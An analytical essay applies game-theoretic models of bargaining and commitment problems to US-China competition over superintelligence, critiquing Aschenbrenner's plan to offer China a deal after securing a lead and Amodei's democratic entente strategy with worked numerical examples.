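In the models so far, a satisfied state that knows the facts always prefers conceding to fighting, however much it has to concede. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, thought this gave a strange account of some wars. Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as his aims became clearer, because it was not prepared to satisfy them. It did not go to war in 1939 out of uncertainty about how much it would take to satisfy him. To explain such cases, Powell looked at what each side expects to happen after a deal.

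Suppose the leader would win a war today with probability p1 and a war at any later time with a higher probability, p2. A war at any time permanently decides who gets the prize. If there is no war, the leader can demand a new division once it is stronger, and the rival expects the leader to take all it can.

To compare outcomes that last for different lengths of time, measure each as an average over time. The future as a whole has weight d and the present period has weight 1 − d. If d is 0.9, for example, the present period counts for a tenth of the total. The rival's choice then works out as follows:

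1. If the rival attacks now, it gets 1 − p1 − c_R on average, since the result is permanent.
2. If it waits, the leader will later take p2 + c_R. This leaves the rival 1 − p2 − c_R, just what it could get by fighting at that point.
3. To persuade the rival to wait, the leader can at most give it the whole prize for the present period. The best possible peace is therefore worth (1 − d) + d·(1 − p2 − c_R) to the rival, which simplifies to 1 − d·(p2 + c_R).
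4. The rival attacks if war now is worth more than this, so if 1 − p1 − c_R > 1 − d·(p2 + c_R). Rearranging gives:

d·p2 − p1 > (1 − d)·c_R

In words, the rival attacks if the leader's future strength, discounted for the delay, exceeds the leader's present strength by more than a small allowance for the rival's costs of war. The formula holds as long as p2 + c_R is at most 1. Above 1, the leader takes everything later, and any further gain in its strength makes no difference to the rival. Fearon derived a condition of the same form in 1995, but his has (1 − d) squared because he counts the cost of war only once, while here it is a lasting loss, as in Powell's 1996 article.

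With d = 0.9, p1 = 0.5 and c_R = 0.2, peace fails once p2 passes about 0.58. Suppose the rival expects p2 to be 0.75. It gets 0.3 on average if it attacks now. If it waits, it will have only 0.05 later, so waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, even if the leader hands over the whole prize in the meantime. The rival therefore attacks, although it has only an even chance of winning and both sides know that a long-term deal would be better for them.

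The leader cannot solve this by promising to be moderate, because it would have an incentive to break the promise once it was stronger, and no court or police force could enforce it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Fearon and Slantchev both stress that a declining state can have reason to fight because of the peace it would otherwise have to accept, even if it does not fear a later attack. Telling Chinese leaders that the United States has no plans to invade would therefore not remove this motive. Fearon interprets the Gulf War in the same way. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled most of the Gulf's oil could have demanded a lot from countries that needed the oil. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but Germany and Austria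 could not have held it to this promise once it was stronger.

A rival's patience, d, also matters. If d is 0.99, even an increase in the leader's win probability from 0.5 to 0.51 is enough to make the rival attack in the example. If d is 0.5, the rival never attacks, because holding the whole prize for the present period is worth more to it than a war. In the model, a government that plans far ahead is therefore more dangerous to a rising leader than a shortsighted one.

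### How fast, and how much the leader will ask

The speed of the shift can matter as much as its size. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in five equal steps instead of one, the rival has no reason to attack at any step, provided that the leader gives it enough along the way. Before the first step, the leader must give the rival three-quarters of the prize for that period. If the leader offered only the existing half, the rival would get 0.275 from waiting and 0.3 from war. Before the last step, the rival must still get 0.55 of the prize for that period.

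Throughout the rise, the leader would have to give the rival more than half of the prize, and could take 0.95 of it only afterward. The 2024 texts predict that China will concede more as the American lead grows, but in this model the United States has to concede first, while China can still fight on reasonable terms.

The threshold of 0.58 assumes that the leader will later take everything it can, which is the worst case for the rival. In the best case, the leader will take only what it could get by fighting, p2 − c_L. The rival cannot count on the leader accepting less than this. Replacing p2 + c_R with p2 − c_L in the calculation above gives the condition for an attack in the best case:

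d·(p2 − c_L) > p1 + c_R

With the same numbers as before, peace now fails only once p2 passes about 0.98. Between 0.58 and 0.98, whether the rival attacks depends on how much it expects the leader to demand. At p2 = 0.75, the rival has a reason to attack if it expects the leader to take 0.95, but not if it expects the leader to take 0.55, even if the leader offers nothing extra beforehand. Powell describes bargaining power as a cushion against bad shifts in military power, because it lets a state keep more of what both sides save by avoiding war.

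The condition for the best case is a version of Powell's general result. If both states care mostly about the future, the condition becomes p2 − p1 > c_L + c_R, which means peace is impossible when p rises in a single period by more than the width of the bargaining range. In the example, p would have to rise by more than 0.4.

Slantchev gives an example with two periods that count equally. A state's chance of winning a war falls from three-quarters in the first period to one-third in the second. The declining state attacks if the combined costs of war are less than a sixth of the prize, even if it would get the whole prize in the first period and the most that the opponent can credibly promise in the second.

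### Three kinds of commitment problem

Fearon described three situations in which states might fail to keep to a deal that both prefer to war, and Powell showed that a large, rapid shift in power causes the failure in all three. The case worked out above is preventive war, in which power shifts because one state is growing or arming faster. The other two are surprise attack and bargaining over things that give their holder power.

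Fearon illustrates the problem of surprise attack with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Knowing that they will meet again does not help, because either could be killed the first time he trusts the other.

Let p_f be a leading state's chance of winning a war if it strikes first, and p_s its chance if the rival strikes first. A deal prevents an attack only if it gives the leader at least p_f − c_L and at most p_s + c_R. No such deal exists if p_f − p_s > c_L + c_R. Suppose the leader would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.3 if the rival did, and that war would again cost each side 0.2. The leader would need at least 0.55, but the rival would concede at most 0.5. Powell points out that a state that keeps talking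 gives the other side the chance to strike first, so each round of talks shifts power.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself. In July 1914, many European leaders thought striking first would bring a huge advantage, but they had previously lived in peace with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages mostly make other problems worse by narrowing the range of deals that can last.

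Of the three, bargaining over things that create power is the most relevant to AI. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, considers two states that bargain repeatedly over territory, where the territory each holds now determines its chance of winning a later war. Fearon found that the states avoid war if small transfers of territory change those odds only slightly, even though each concession invites another. The stronger state takes a little at a time, never enough for the weaker one to go to war over, so the weaker one gives in each time.

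Where this process ends depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning a war. If a little extra land makes a big military difference, an initially weaker state shrinks until it has almost nothing or disappears. If land makes little difference, the two states usually end up with a fairly equal and stable division.

War becomes possible if giving up a little territory makes the other state's odds of winning jump, for example because the territory includes a mountain pass. The weaker state may then prefer to fight because it can't give up just part of the advantage. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more. The Soviet Union invaded, and both countries suffered heavy losses.

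In Fearon's model, a jump of any size in the odds of winning can cause a war. Powell showed that this depends on Fearon's assumptions about the losses from war and about bargaining power. If war would permanently destroy a fifth of the prize and the satisfied state has all the bargaining power, the odds have to jump by at least a quarter to cause a war.

Chips, data centers and trained models are clearly sources of power. If China agreed to limit its computing clusters, it would weaken its position in the next negotiation, so its leaders would have to consider what Washington would ask for then. Governments can adjust chip limits in small steps, so Fearon's theory suggests that the leading country could tighten them gradually without causing a war. A deal that let only the United States build superintelligence would be more like giving up the mountain pass. If the deal made later resistance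 hopeless, China might prefer to fight rather than accept it, even after accepting many smaller concessions.

Powell (2004) found the same mechanism in other scholars' models of coups, secessionist civil wars and party politics. The evidence that it causes real wars is weaker. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell admits that a shift larger than the whole bargaining surplus may seem implausible, partly because a state falling behind can spend more on arms. The best statistical support he cites comes from American state legislatures, where parties that expect to lose control are more likely to constrain their successors. For wars, he relies mainly on a study of 30 randomly chosen civil wars, which linked changes in foreign support for one side to the end of the fighting. He calls the importance of shifting power an open question. Aschenbrenner's claim that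 a lead of one to three years would be militarily decisive implies a shift of about the necessary size, but that claim is uncertain.

### What the model leaves out

Real governments contain groups with their own interests, so their decisions don't always reflect the costs and benefits for the whole country. In one of Powell's models, the group in power can choose a war that is bad for the country if victory would improve its chances of staying in office. This temptation grows with the odds of winning and the value of holding power. Leaders facing demands might also reject a settlement that is good for their country if it threatens their own position. In 1991, Saddam might have seen a settlement as fatal to him even if it looked generous to Iraq. Chinese leaders might likewise refuse a settlement that would make most Chinese people better off if it weakened the Communist Party's hold on power.

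The simple model also assumes that peace costs nothing. In 1953 Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of staying permanently ready to inflict greater losses on the Soviet Union than it could inflict on the United States. He feared that this cost "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. Powell shows that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat, even if the balance of power is not shifting. A long and expensive AI race could give states a similar reason to fight.

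Another assumption is that the states can divide the prize in any proportion. Some prizes seem indivisible. The dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was over who would become king of Spain, and alternating between two kings would have been absurd. Fearon thinks that indivisible prizes are rare, because states can usually add money or concessions on other issues to a deal. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Prizes can also be allocated by lottery, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts.

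Powell argues that indivisibility is really another commitment problem. Two states could hold a lottery with the same odds as a war and avoid the damage of fighting, but the loser would then have a reason to ignore the result and fight. Being first to superintelligence looks like an indivisible prize. Two governments could in principle agree on which of them would build it and how to compensate the other, but the one that built it might then be strong enough to withhold the compensation.

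Finally, the examples assume that both sides know p and the costs of war, and that no third power can join either side. Real governments have to guess at p and the costs, and they may hide what they know or exaggerate their strength. This is a second general explanation for failed bargaining, alongside commitment problems. Even with both explanations, the theory is better at showing how war can happen than at predicting when it will. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is much like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

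## June 2024: offering China a deal once victory is clear

In a few pages of his chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner advises the United States to build an AI lead of about two years and to offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. He advises against relying on a treaty while the two countries are close in AI. His plan requires a large, rapid shift in power, which is when bargaining between states is most likely to break down.

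### From the lead to the offer

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who he thinks could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a lead of two or three years in AI would become a lead of 20 or 30 years in weapons, the gap he sees between the American-led coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

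He then argues that less time might be needed. If AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly, which he and others call an intelligence explosion, AI could go from roughly human level to far above it in a few months. The side with the better systems might then win before building much new hardware, for example by hacking the other side's armed forces or threatening its leaders with small drone swarms.

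The most important step in the argument concerns nuclear weapons, because they are China's main means of inflicting heavy losses on the US even if the US wins. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, that millions of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He expects the country leading in AI to be able to destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties".

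He calls the idea of an early treaty fanciful. He argues that the two governments would take the dangers of AI seriously only once they understood its power, but by then each would also see that falling a few months behind could be permanent. Either could gain a decisive advantage by secretly starting a crash program, and each would fear that the other was doing so. He adds that climate treaties have not gone well, even though he considers climate change a much easier problem.

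This is why he wants a lead first. He thinks the United States is ahead but could easily lose its advantage, since China can steal American methods and may be able to build power stations and data centers faster. He estimates that China added about as much electricity capacity over the previous decade as the United States has in total.

### What each side would promise

China would accept a set of safety norms and a ban on the spread of superintelligence. In return, the United States would guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology.

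In a later chapter, Aschenbrenner describes in more detail a similar offer to a broad group of countries, including some non-democracies. The United States and its allies would promise not to use superintelligence offensively against these countries. In return, these countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI they deploy, and accept limits on uses with both civilian and military value. If China had to accept the same terms, it would give up what he considers the basis of all future military power. He does not explain who would check compliance, or what China could do if the United States broke its word.

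The terms also conflict with each other. To make sure that China had no secret project, the United States would have to know what was happening in Chinese data centers, which Chinese officials would hardly call non-interference. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of his forecasts, quotes him saying in an interview that the contest would decide, among other things, "whether the CCP survives", and presents the line as a summary of his whole outlook. A Chinese leader who read that line would have trouble believing a guarantee of non-interference.

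### The offer as a bargain

In terms of the bargaining model, Aschenbrenner assumes that the leader's chance of winning (p) is close to 1 and that a war would cost it almost nothing (c_L near 0). He also assumes that both facts are common knowledge, meaning each side knows them and knows that the other does. Finally, he assumes that the leader will keep a promise nobody could punish it for breaking.

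If p is 1 and c_L is 0, the leader can get the whole prize by fighting, so the bargaining range shrinks to the single point where the leader gets everything. Anything the deal left to China, including control over its own affairs, would be a voluntary concession. Washington might have decent reasons to make it, but China could not force it to.

Aschenbrenner's reason for generosity is that the United States would "rather avoid a feverish standoff" or a last attempt by China to sabotage Western AI. That reason holds only while China can still do serious damage. The offer therefore has a commitment problem, because the danger that led the United States to make the promise would be gone when the time came to keep it.

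Aschenbrenner gives some evidence that breaking the promise would be tempting. In a passage about the power to crush opposition, he writes that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist "the terrible temptation to use this power". He hopes that American constitutional traditions will be strong enough to restrain its use. Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt this in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that the few people controlling such a system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States too, which would make a coup much more likely to succeed. China would then have to trust whoever ended up in control, as well as the president who signed the deal.

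The objection to early treaties also applies to a late deal. The United States would be strong enough to stop China from breaking out, but its lead would make the problem of American cheating worse, because China could not stop the United States from doing the same.

### An offer that comes when attack is most tempting

The United States would make its offer once it was clear that it would win, but before it had won. During that gap, China would know what was coming and still have some ability to prevent it.

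With the numbers used earlier (p1 = 0.5, c_R = 0.2 and d = 0.9), attacking now is worth 0.3 to China. After a decisive shift, the United States could take everything, so waiting is worth at most 0.1, and only if the United States hands over the whole prize before the shift. Peace would hold only if war cost China at least 0.4, twice as much as in the example.

The required cost is d − p1, so it depends heavily on how strong the leader already is when the rival understands what is happening:

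| Leader's chance of winning if the rival attacks now (p1) | Cost of war needed to deter the rival (c_R), with d = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 |

The offer is therefore safest if China doesn't learn that it will lose until it has almost lost. If the outcome becomes clear while the two sides are still evenly matched, China has a strong reason to attack when it receives the offer. For a more patient government, with d at 0.99, the 0.4 in the table rises to 0.49.

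A believable promise would change this. If China keeps its present half of the prize for now and is certain of keeping a share s afterward, waiting is worth 0.05 + 0.9s, which exceeds 0.3 once s passes about 0.28. But if Chinese leaders thought the United States had only a 50% chance of keeping its word, and expected nothing otherwise, the promised share would have to be about 0.56.

Such a promise would influence China as soon as it saw the shift coming. Aschenbrenner's case against early treaties is a reason to doubt Chinese promises made at that stage, but not a reason for the United States to delay its own. Washington could say years in advance how it would treat a China that had fallen behind. If it waited until victory was clear, Chinese leaders would have to guess the terms while they could still fight over them.

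Aschenbrenner predicts "tremendous" incentives to strike first, at least initially. He explains in a footnote that there will be limited time before one side gains a permanent lead, and that its rivals will want to disable its computing clusters before it can turn superintelligence into missile defenses or drone swarms. He wants the US government to protect data centers from sabotage and attack. He also worries about Taiwan, because some forecasters expected China to be ready to invade in 2027, the year he thought AGI might arrive.

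He does not connect this footnote to the offer. A Chinese government that followed the footnote's reasoning would strike as soon as it saw one side pulling away, before an American government following his plan was certain enough of victory to make the offer. The offer could therefore prevent a last-ditch attack only if China had already passed up better opportunities to attack.

### Reasons China might not attack

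China might not start a preventive war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) criticizes racing but gives two good reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Officials who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction until it is too late, and an attack may be too dangerous or may not work. Both China and the United States have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over something that looks as harmless as a software project.

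Late recognition by China would help Aschenbrenner's plan a great deal, because it would move China toward the bottom of the table. But he predicts that the Chinese government will take notice as AI companies reach valuations of $10 trillion and the United States builds trillion-dollar clusters. American leaders have also spoken openly about the stakes; Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" And the plan works only if Chinese leaders eventually understand their position, since otherwise they would see no reason to accept the deal. They would have to remain unaware of it for as long as they could fight back, then understand it almost immediately.

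A stronger defense of the plan is that, until the United States can disarm China, China would lose far more in a full nuclear war than 0.4 of anything it might gain by attacking. So China could be afraid to attack at every moment before it became helpless.

Katzke and Futerman reply that China could launch a limited attack on data centers and chip factories, with cyber weapons or conventional missiles, and hope that the United States would not escalate. American leaders would also risk their own cities by escalating. The deterrent would then be the chance that a limited attack grows into something worse. Suppose a limited attack costs China 0.1 of the prize, and nuclear war would add a cost of 2, twice the value of everything in dispute. A 15 percent chance of escalation brings the expected cost to 0.4, which is enough to keep the peace in the example. That probability does not seem especially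 high for missile strikes on American soil, though it might be for an untraceable cyberattack.

Rendall and colleagues think a government might run such a risk anyway, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the other side's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A government that expected to be permanently at another country's mercy would have more at stake than Kennedy did, since the missiles in Cuba did not threaten to end American independence.

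Fearon, whose model of bargaining underlies much of this argument, questions whether the United States could ever disarm China. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that if AI could break into the computers that control nuclear weapons, the lagging country could disconnect them from outside networks. If AI made missile defenses nearly perfect, that country could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leading country's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. A strike against all of a country's nuclear forces would also have to work the first time, with no realistic test beforehand.

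If Fearon is right, c_L stays high however good American AI becomes, and an American threat of war may never be believable. China would then have little reason to attack and equally little reason to concede. Both the plan's leverage and its danger come from the ability to disarm China.

Nobody can be sure Fearon is right, because he is reasoning about inventions that do not exist yet. Rendall and colleagues cite a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. False beliefs could also matter as much as true ones. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND warns that the mere fear of a disarming strike could motivate a preventive attack, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, expects a state in that position to feel an "imperative to strike first". In the worst case, Chinese leaders would believe Aschenbrenner and attack, even though the United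 States could never have done what he described.

The plan has another advantage, which he mentions only in passing. He thinks superintelligence could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. If a peaceful transition made the total prize ten times as large, and a war now would prevent that growth, China in the example above would need a believable promise of only about 3 percent of the later total to prefer waiting. This is a good reason to center an offer on shared benefits, though the argument applies best to things like medicine and income. Chinese leaders also care a lot about their government's independence and its rank among other powers, which do not grow with the world economy.

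### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner also wants to use part of the lead for safety research, either by pausing for about six months or by devoting a large part of the available computing power to it. Whether the United States could give up that time and still have a decisive lead depends on how long a decisive lead has to be, which he puts at one to three years. With a two-year lead, the United States would have twelve months for safety if one year is enough and no time to spare if two are needed. If three are needed, its lead would be too short even without a pause. In his fastest scenario, a few months would be decisive, so most of the lead would be available for safety work. But he also expects control to be hardest in that scenario, because AI systems would go from familiar to far beyond human understanding in less than a year.

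A month also matters more during an intelligence explosion than before it. He expects automated researchers to fit a decade of progress in AI methods into one year, so a six-month pause at that stage would give up about five years of progress at the old pace. In one of his examples, officials consider delaying the next training run by three months because the safety measurements are ambiguous. Then they learn that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead with it, and he leaves open what they should do.

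Cutting the pause short to preserve leverage might not work either. A threat to use superintelligence is more believable if the leader trusts its own systems. If American officials were unsure they could control the systems, using them in a war would be dangerous for the United States too, which in the model raises c_L and weakens the threat. Some of the time spent on safety would therefore strengthen the American position even as the lead shrank.

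A pause would also help keep the peace by reducing the advantage that China expected the United States to have later, and with it China's reason to attack. But a lead long enough for a careful pause would be long enough to frighten China. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed rival is unlikely to risk war if it thinks it has a good chance of winning the race itself. That would require a very close race, which would leave no extra time for safety.

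China could remove much of this tension by pausing at the same time, since the lead would then stay the same. Aschenbrenner's argument against treaties is weakest in this case. If the United States was going to pause for six months anyway, it would lose little by asking China to do the same. If China agreed and then cheated, the United States would still be 18 months ahead, as it would have been after pausing alone. The agreement would add risk only if it led American officials to pause for longer or relax their security.

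### The dispute over "AGI realism"

Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that the dangers are serious but manageable, an outlook he calls "AGI realism". He contrasts it with the views of people who want to stop AI development indefinitely and of those who deny that it is dangerous. Lawfare pointed out in 2024 that he was using the same forecasts to raise money for his investment fund. That is a good reason to examine the forecasts carefully, but it has little bearing on the offer to China.

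Katzke and Futerman accept the realist premises for the sake of argument and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and governments know it, rivals have a reason to attack. Losing control of a system that powerful would also be a catastrophe for the country that built it, and whoever did control it could rule that country. They add that China will keep up if it can steal American research, and may turn to force if it can't.

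They conclude that the two governments face what game theorists call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Aschenbrenner in effect argues that racing alone is worth more than 2. If it were worth 12, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did, and a treaty would be as fragile as he claims.

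The number depends largely on whether the winner could control what it had built. A government that expected to lose control would gain nothing by breaking a treaty. *Panda vs. Eagle*, an essay that accepts much of Aschenbrenner's analysis, recommends cooperation with China partly because AGI may not be controllable. Aschenbrenner calls reliable control of superhuman AI an unsolved problem, though he is optimistic that researchers can solve it. Katzke and Futerman concede that doubt about control is not always enough to stop a race. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise, so a US government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead.

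Even a government that preferred mutual restraint would need to know that the other side was complying. Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would be large and easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think almost the opposite, because military and civilian AI are often identical and inspectors would have to look deep into each country's military and economic secrets. Brundage thinks nobody could monitor every AI system, but the most advanced ones need so many chips that governments could keep track of the computing power. His view seems the most plausible as long as the most capable systems need enormous clusters, but it gets weaker as better methods allow smaller clusters to do the same work.

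Other critics object to the effect of Aschenbrenner's essay. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that he presents a contest between nations as a fact while helping to bring it about. It cites the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that in the twentieth century, appeals to national security tended to prevail over appeals to protect humanity. The objection has some merit, because an American essay explaining how to disarm China gives Chinese military planners a reason to worry. The evidence since then is mixed. Rendall and colleagues find that Americans now commonly talk of a race, but they wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

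Even if America built powerful AI first, China and others could still develop it later. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong summarized the essay *Contain and Verify* as making this argument. The essay's proposals include a treaty under which the US and China would limit their AI development and verify each other's limits. Aschenbrenner's answer is that the leader would enforce nonproliferation, but it would have to do so for decades, against countries whose researchers already knew that superintelligence was possible. In 1998, when no other country came close to American power, India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons despite American pressure and the threat of sanctions.

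## The democratic coalition strategy from October 2024 to 2026

Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States build a lead and then make China a single offer. Amodei's entente strategy, published four months later, is more gradual. A coalition of democracies would reward countries that join, and the countries outside would become fewer and more isolated until they gave in too. Because the strategy relies partly on rewards, it could in principle succeed even if China never believed an American threat of war.

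### The steps of the plan

Amodei is very hopeful about what AI will do for health, but he sees "no strong reason" to expect it to favor democracy or peace. It can help both sides in a conflict, and it makes propaganda and surveillance more effective. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, and he proposes roughly these steps:

1. The democracies secure their supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, and block or delay their adversaries' access to both.
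2. They scale up AI quickly and gain a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one".
3. They use it to achieve military superiority, which he calls the stick.
4. They offer the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries that agree to support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy.
5. Their worst adversaries, by now isolated, decide to stop competing, because they would rather share the benefits than face a stronger enemy.

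He warns that this will take "extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick", but he doesn't say what the balance should be. In a footnote, he says "entente strategy" is the title of a forthcoming RAND paper setting out roughly the same plan. RAND does not seem to have published a paper with that title in the two years since.

The closest match to Amodei's entente strategy may be *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, December 2024), which urged the United States to work with its allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Its four authors included Jason Matheny, then the head of RAND, and Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* a few months later. RAND's later publications, such as the strategy by Frelinger and Mueller, have mostly taken other approaches. The fullest public account of the entente strategy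 therefore seems to be Amodei's own, in one paragraph from 2024 and several later essays.

### Threats, benefits and isolation

Amodei's plan is meant to give a rival three reasons to accept an offer. Refusing carries the threat of war, accepting brings shared benefits, and as the coalition grows, a rival that refuses has fewer countries to trade and cooperate with.

Benefits can sometimes produce a deal when threats cannot. In the earlier example, each side holds half of the prize and would lose 0.2 by fighting a war, whoever wins. If the coalition has a 65 percent chance of winning, it expects 0.45 from a war, which is less than the 0.5 it already has, so China can ignore its threats. Now suppose the coalition wants China to accept limits on its AI that would leave China 0.2 worse off and the coalition 0.2 better off. In return, the coalition offers medicines, AI services and trade that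 are worth 0.3 to China, and gives up 0.05 to provide them. China ends up with 0.6 and the coalition with 0.65, so both are better off.

This works only if the coalition can withhold the benefits from a rival that refuses, and if the rival expects to receive them after it has made its concession. Let b be the value of the benefits to the rival and g the cost to the rival of what it gives up. Let q be the chance that the coalition delivers the benefits, and w the fraction of them that the rival would get anyway. Compared with the present division, accepting is worth q·b − g and refusing is worth w·b. The rival therefore accepts if:

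(q − w)·b > g

With b at 0.3 and g at 0.2, q has to exceed w by more than two-thirds:

| Chance of delivery (q) | Fraction the rival gets anyway (w) | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Accept |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.62 | Refuse |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 | Refuse |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.56 | Accept, but only just |

Isolation makes these conditions easier to meet. If staying outside the coalition leaves China worse off by 0.1, q has to exceed w by only a third. Moderate isolation can therefore make up for a lot of doubt about the coalition's promises.

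But isolating China would also be expensive for the countries doing it. China is the largest trading partner of more than a hundred countries, many of which would prefer to deal with both sides. They also have an alternative to American AI, because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lets anyone download models that in early 2025 came close to the best American ones on some tasks. A government that can get a good model for free has less reason to accept political conditions for a somewhat better one.

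### Which benefits the coalition could withhold

Many of the benefits Amodei describes would be hard to keep from a country that refused to join. He hopes AI will help eradicate diseases and slow climate change. Nobody can eradicate a disease worldwide while leaving out China's 1.4 billion people, and lower emissions help every country. The coalition could refuse to sell new drugs to China, but Chinese companies would probably copy many of them. Few democratic governments would want to defend denying Chinese patients a cancer drug because of a dispute over data centers.

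Amodei doesn't seem to want to withhold such things anyway. In a footnote to *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from January 2025, he wrote that the aim was to prevent China from gaining military dominance and that "everyone should be able to benefit from AI". This is humane, but if China gets all the benefits whatever it does, w is 1 and the offer gives it no reason to concede anything. He may have meant that everyone could benefit by accepting the coalition's terms, but the footnote doesn't mention any.

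Access to the best models is easier to withhold. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Fudan University, *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework*, 2026). The suspension showed that Washington can cut off access overnight, which keeps w low. But it also gave every foreign government, including friendly ones, a reason to doubt that access will last. A country that had permanently given up its own AI program in exchange for American models would have had nothing comparable to fall back on.

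Chips may be the most valuable thing the coalition could offer China. The coalition would also be more reluctant to deliver them than anything else, because China could use them to start competing again.

### Giving up the ability to compete

The plan's main request of China is that it "give up competing with democracies". This is a lot to ask if AI becomes the main source of military and economic power for any nation, as Amodei himself expects in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A country that stopped competing in AI would then also give up much of its ability to bargain later.

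Suppose China accepts and gets a payoff of 0.6 in the first period. By the second period it has fallen far behind, so the coalition can cut its benefits and leave it with 0.15 from then on. If China refuses and keeps competing, it gets 0.5 at first and 0.3 later, because it is behind. If the later periods carry a weight of 0.9, as before, accepting is worth 0.195 and refusing is worth 0.32. To prefer accepting, China would have to expect at least about 0.29 in the later periods. Better terms at the start would help only a little, because the first period carries a tenth of the total weight.

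China would give up far more than almost any other country by promising not to compete, though Amodei writes that the holdouts would be taking "the same bargain as the rest of the world". Brazil and Indonesia, for example, have little prospect of building the world's best AI, so they would give up almost nothing. The coalition might therefore recruit a hundred countries without learning much about whether China would join.

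China could also wait out the lead. Suppose it would lose 0.5 units a year from isolation and missed benefits by staying outside the coalition, until it had comparable AI of its own. Suppose also that it would lose 0.2 units a year by permanently halting its most advanced work. Over ten years, China would lose 1.5 units by waiting out a three-year lead and 2 units by halting, so waiting would be better. Halting would be better only if China expected the lead to last more than four years.

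Amodei's remark that even a temporary advantage would be enough is therefore doubtful. It would be enough if the coalition could make it last, which he considers possible because AI can help build better AI. But if Chinese leaders expected that, they might have a reason to attack while they still could, as they might under Aschenbrenner's plan.

### The rulers' own survival

The strategy openly aims to spread democracy. Amodei wants democracies to set the terms for powerful AI partly to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. He hopes democracies will provide information and AI services that autocracies cannot block. For example, he imagines a superhumanly effective AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević's government in Serbia. Everyone would have it in their pocket, and it would help dissidents around the world.

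He goes further in *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, where he supports helping democracies use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside. He also raises the possibility that people will no longer be able to accept autocracy once powerful AI exists, just as industrialization made feudalism unworkable.

Chinese leaders might therefore see the bargain as a threat to their hold on power, even if it would make China richer. Suppose accepting is worth 0.6 to them if they stay in power and nothing if they lose it, while refusing is safe and worth 0.5. They would refuse if they thought accepting added more than a one-in-six chance of losing power.

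Refusing might not be safe either, since the coalition would be helping dissidents in countries that stayed outside. This pressure would give Chinese leaders a reason to accept only if accepting ended it. Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat has to come with an assurance, because someone who expects to suffer either way gains nothing by giving in.

Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Chinese leaders might not believe the promise, but it addresses what they probably care about most. Amodei could not easily propose the same promise. He thinks the Chinese people would suffer most from AI-enabled repression, so leaving their government alone would mean giving up one of his main goals.

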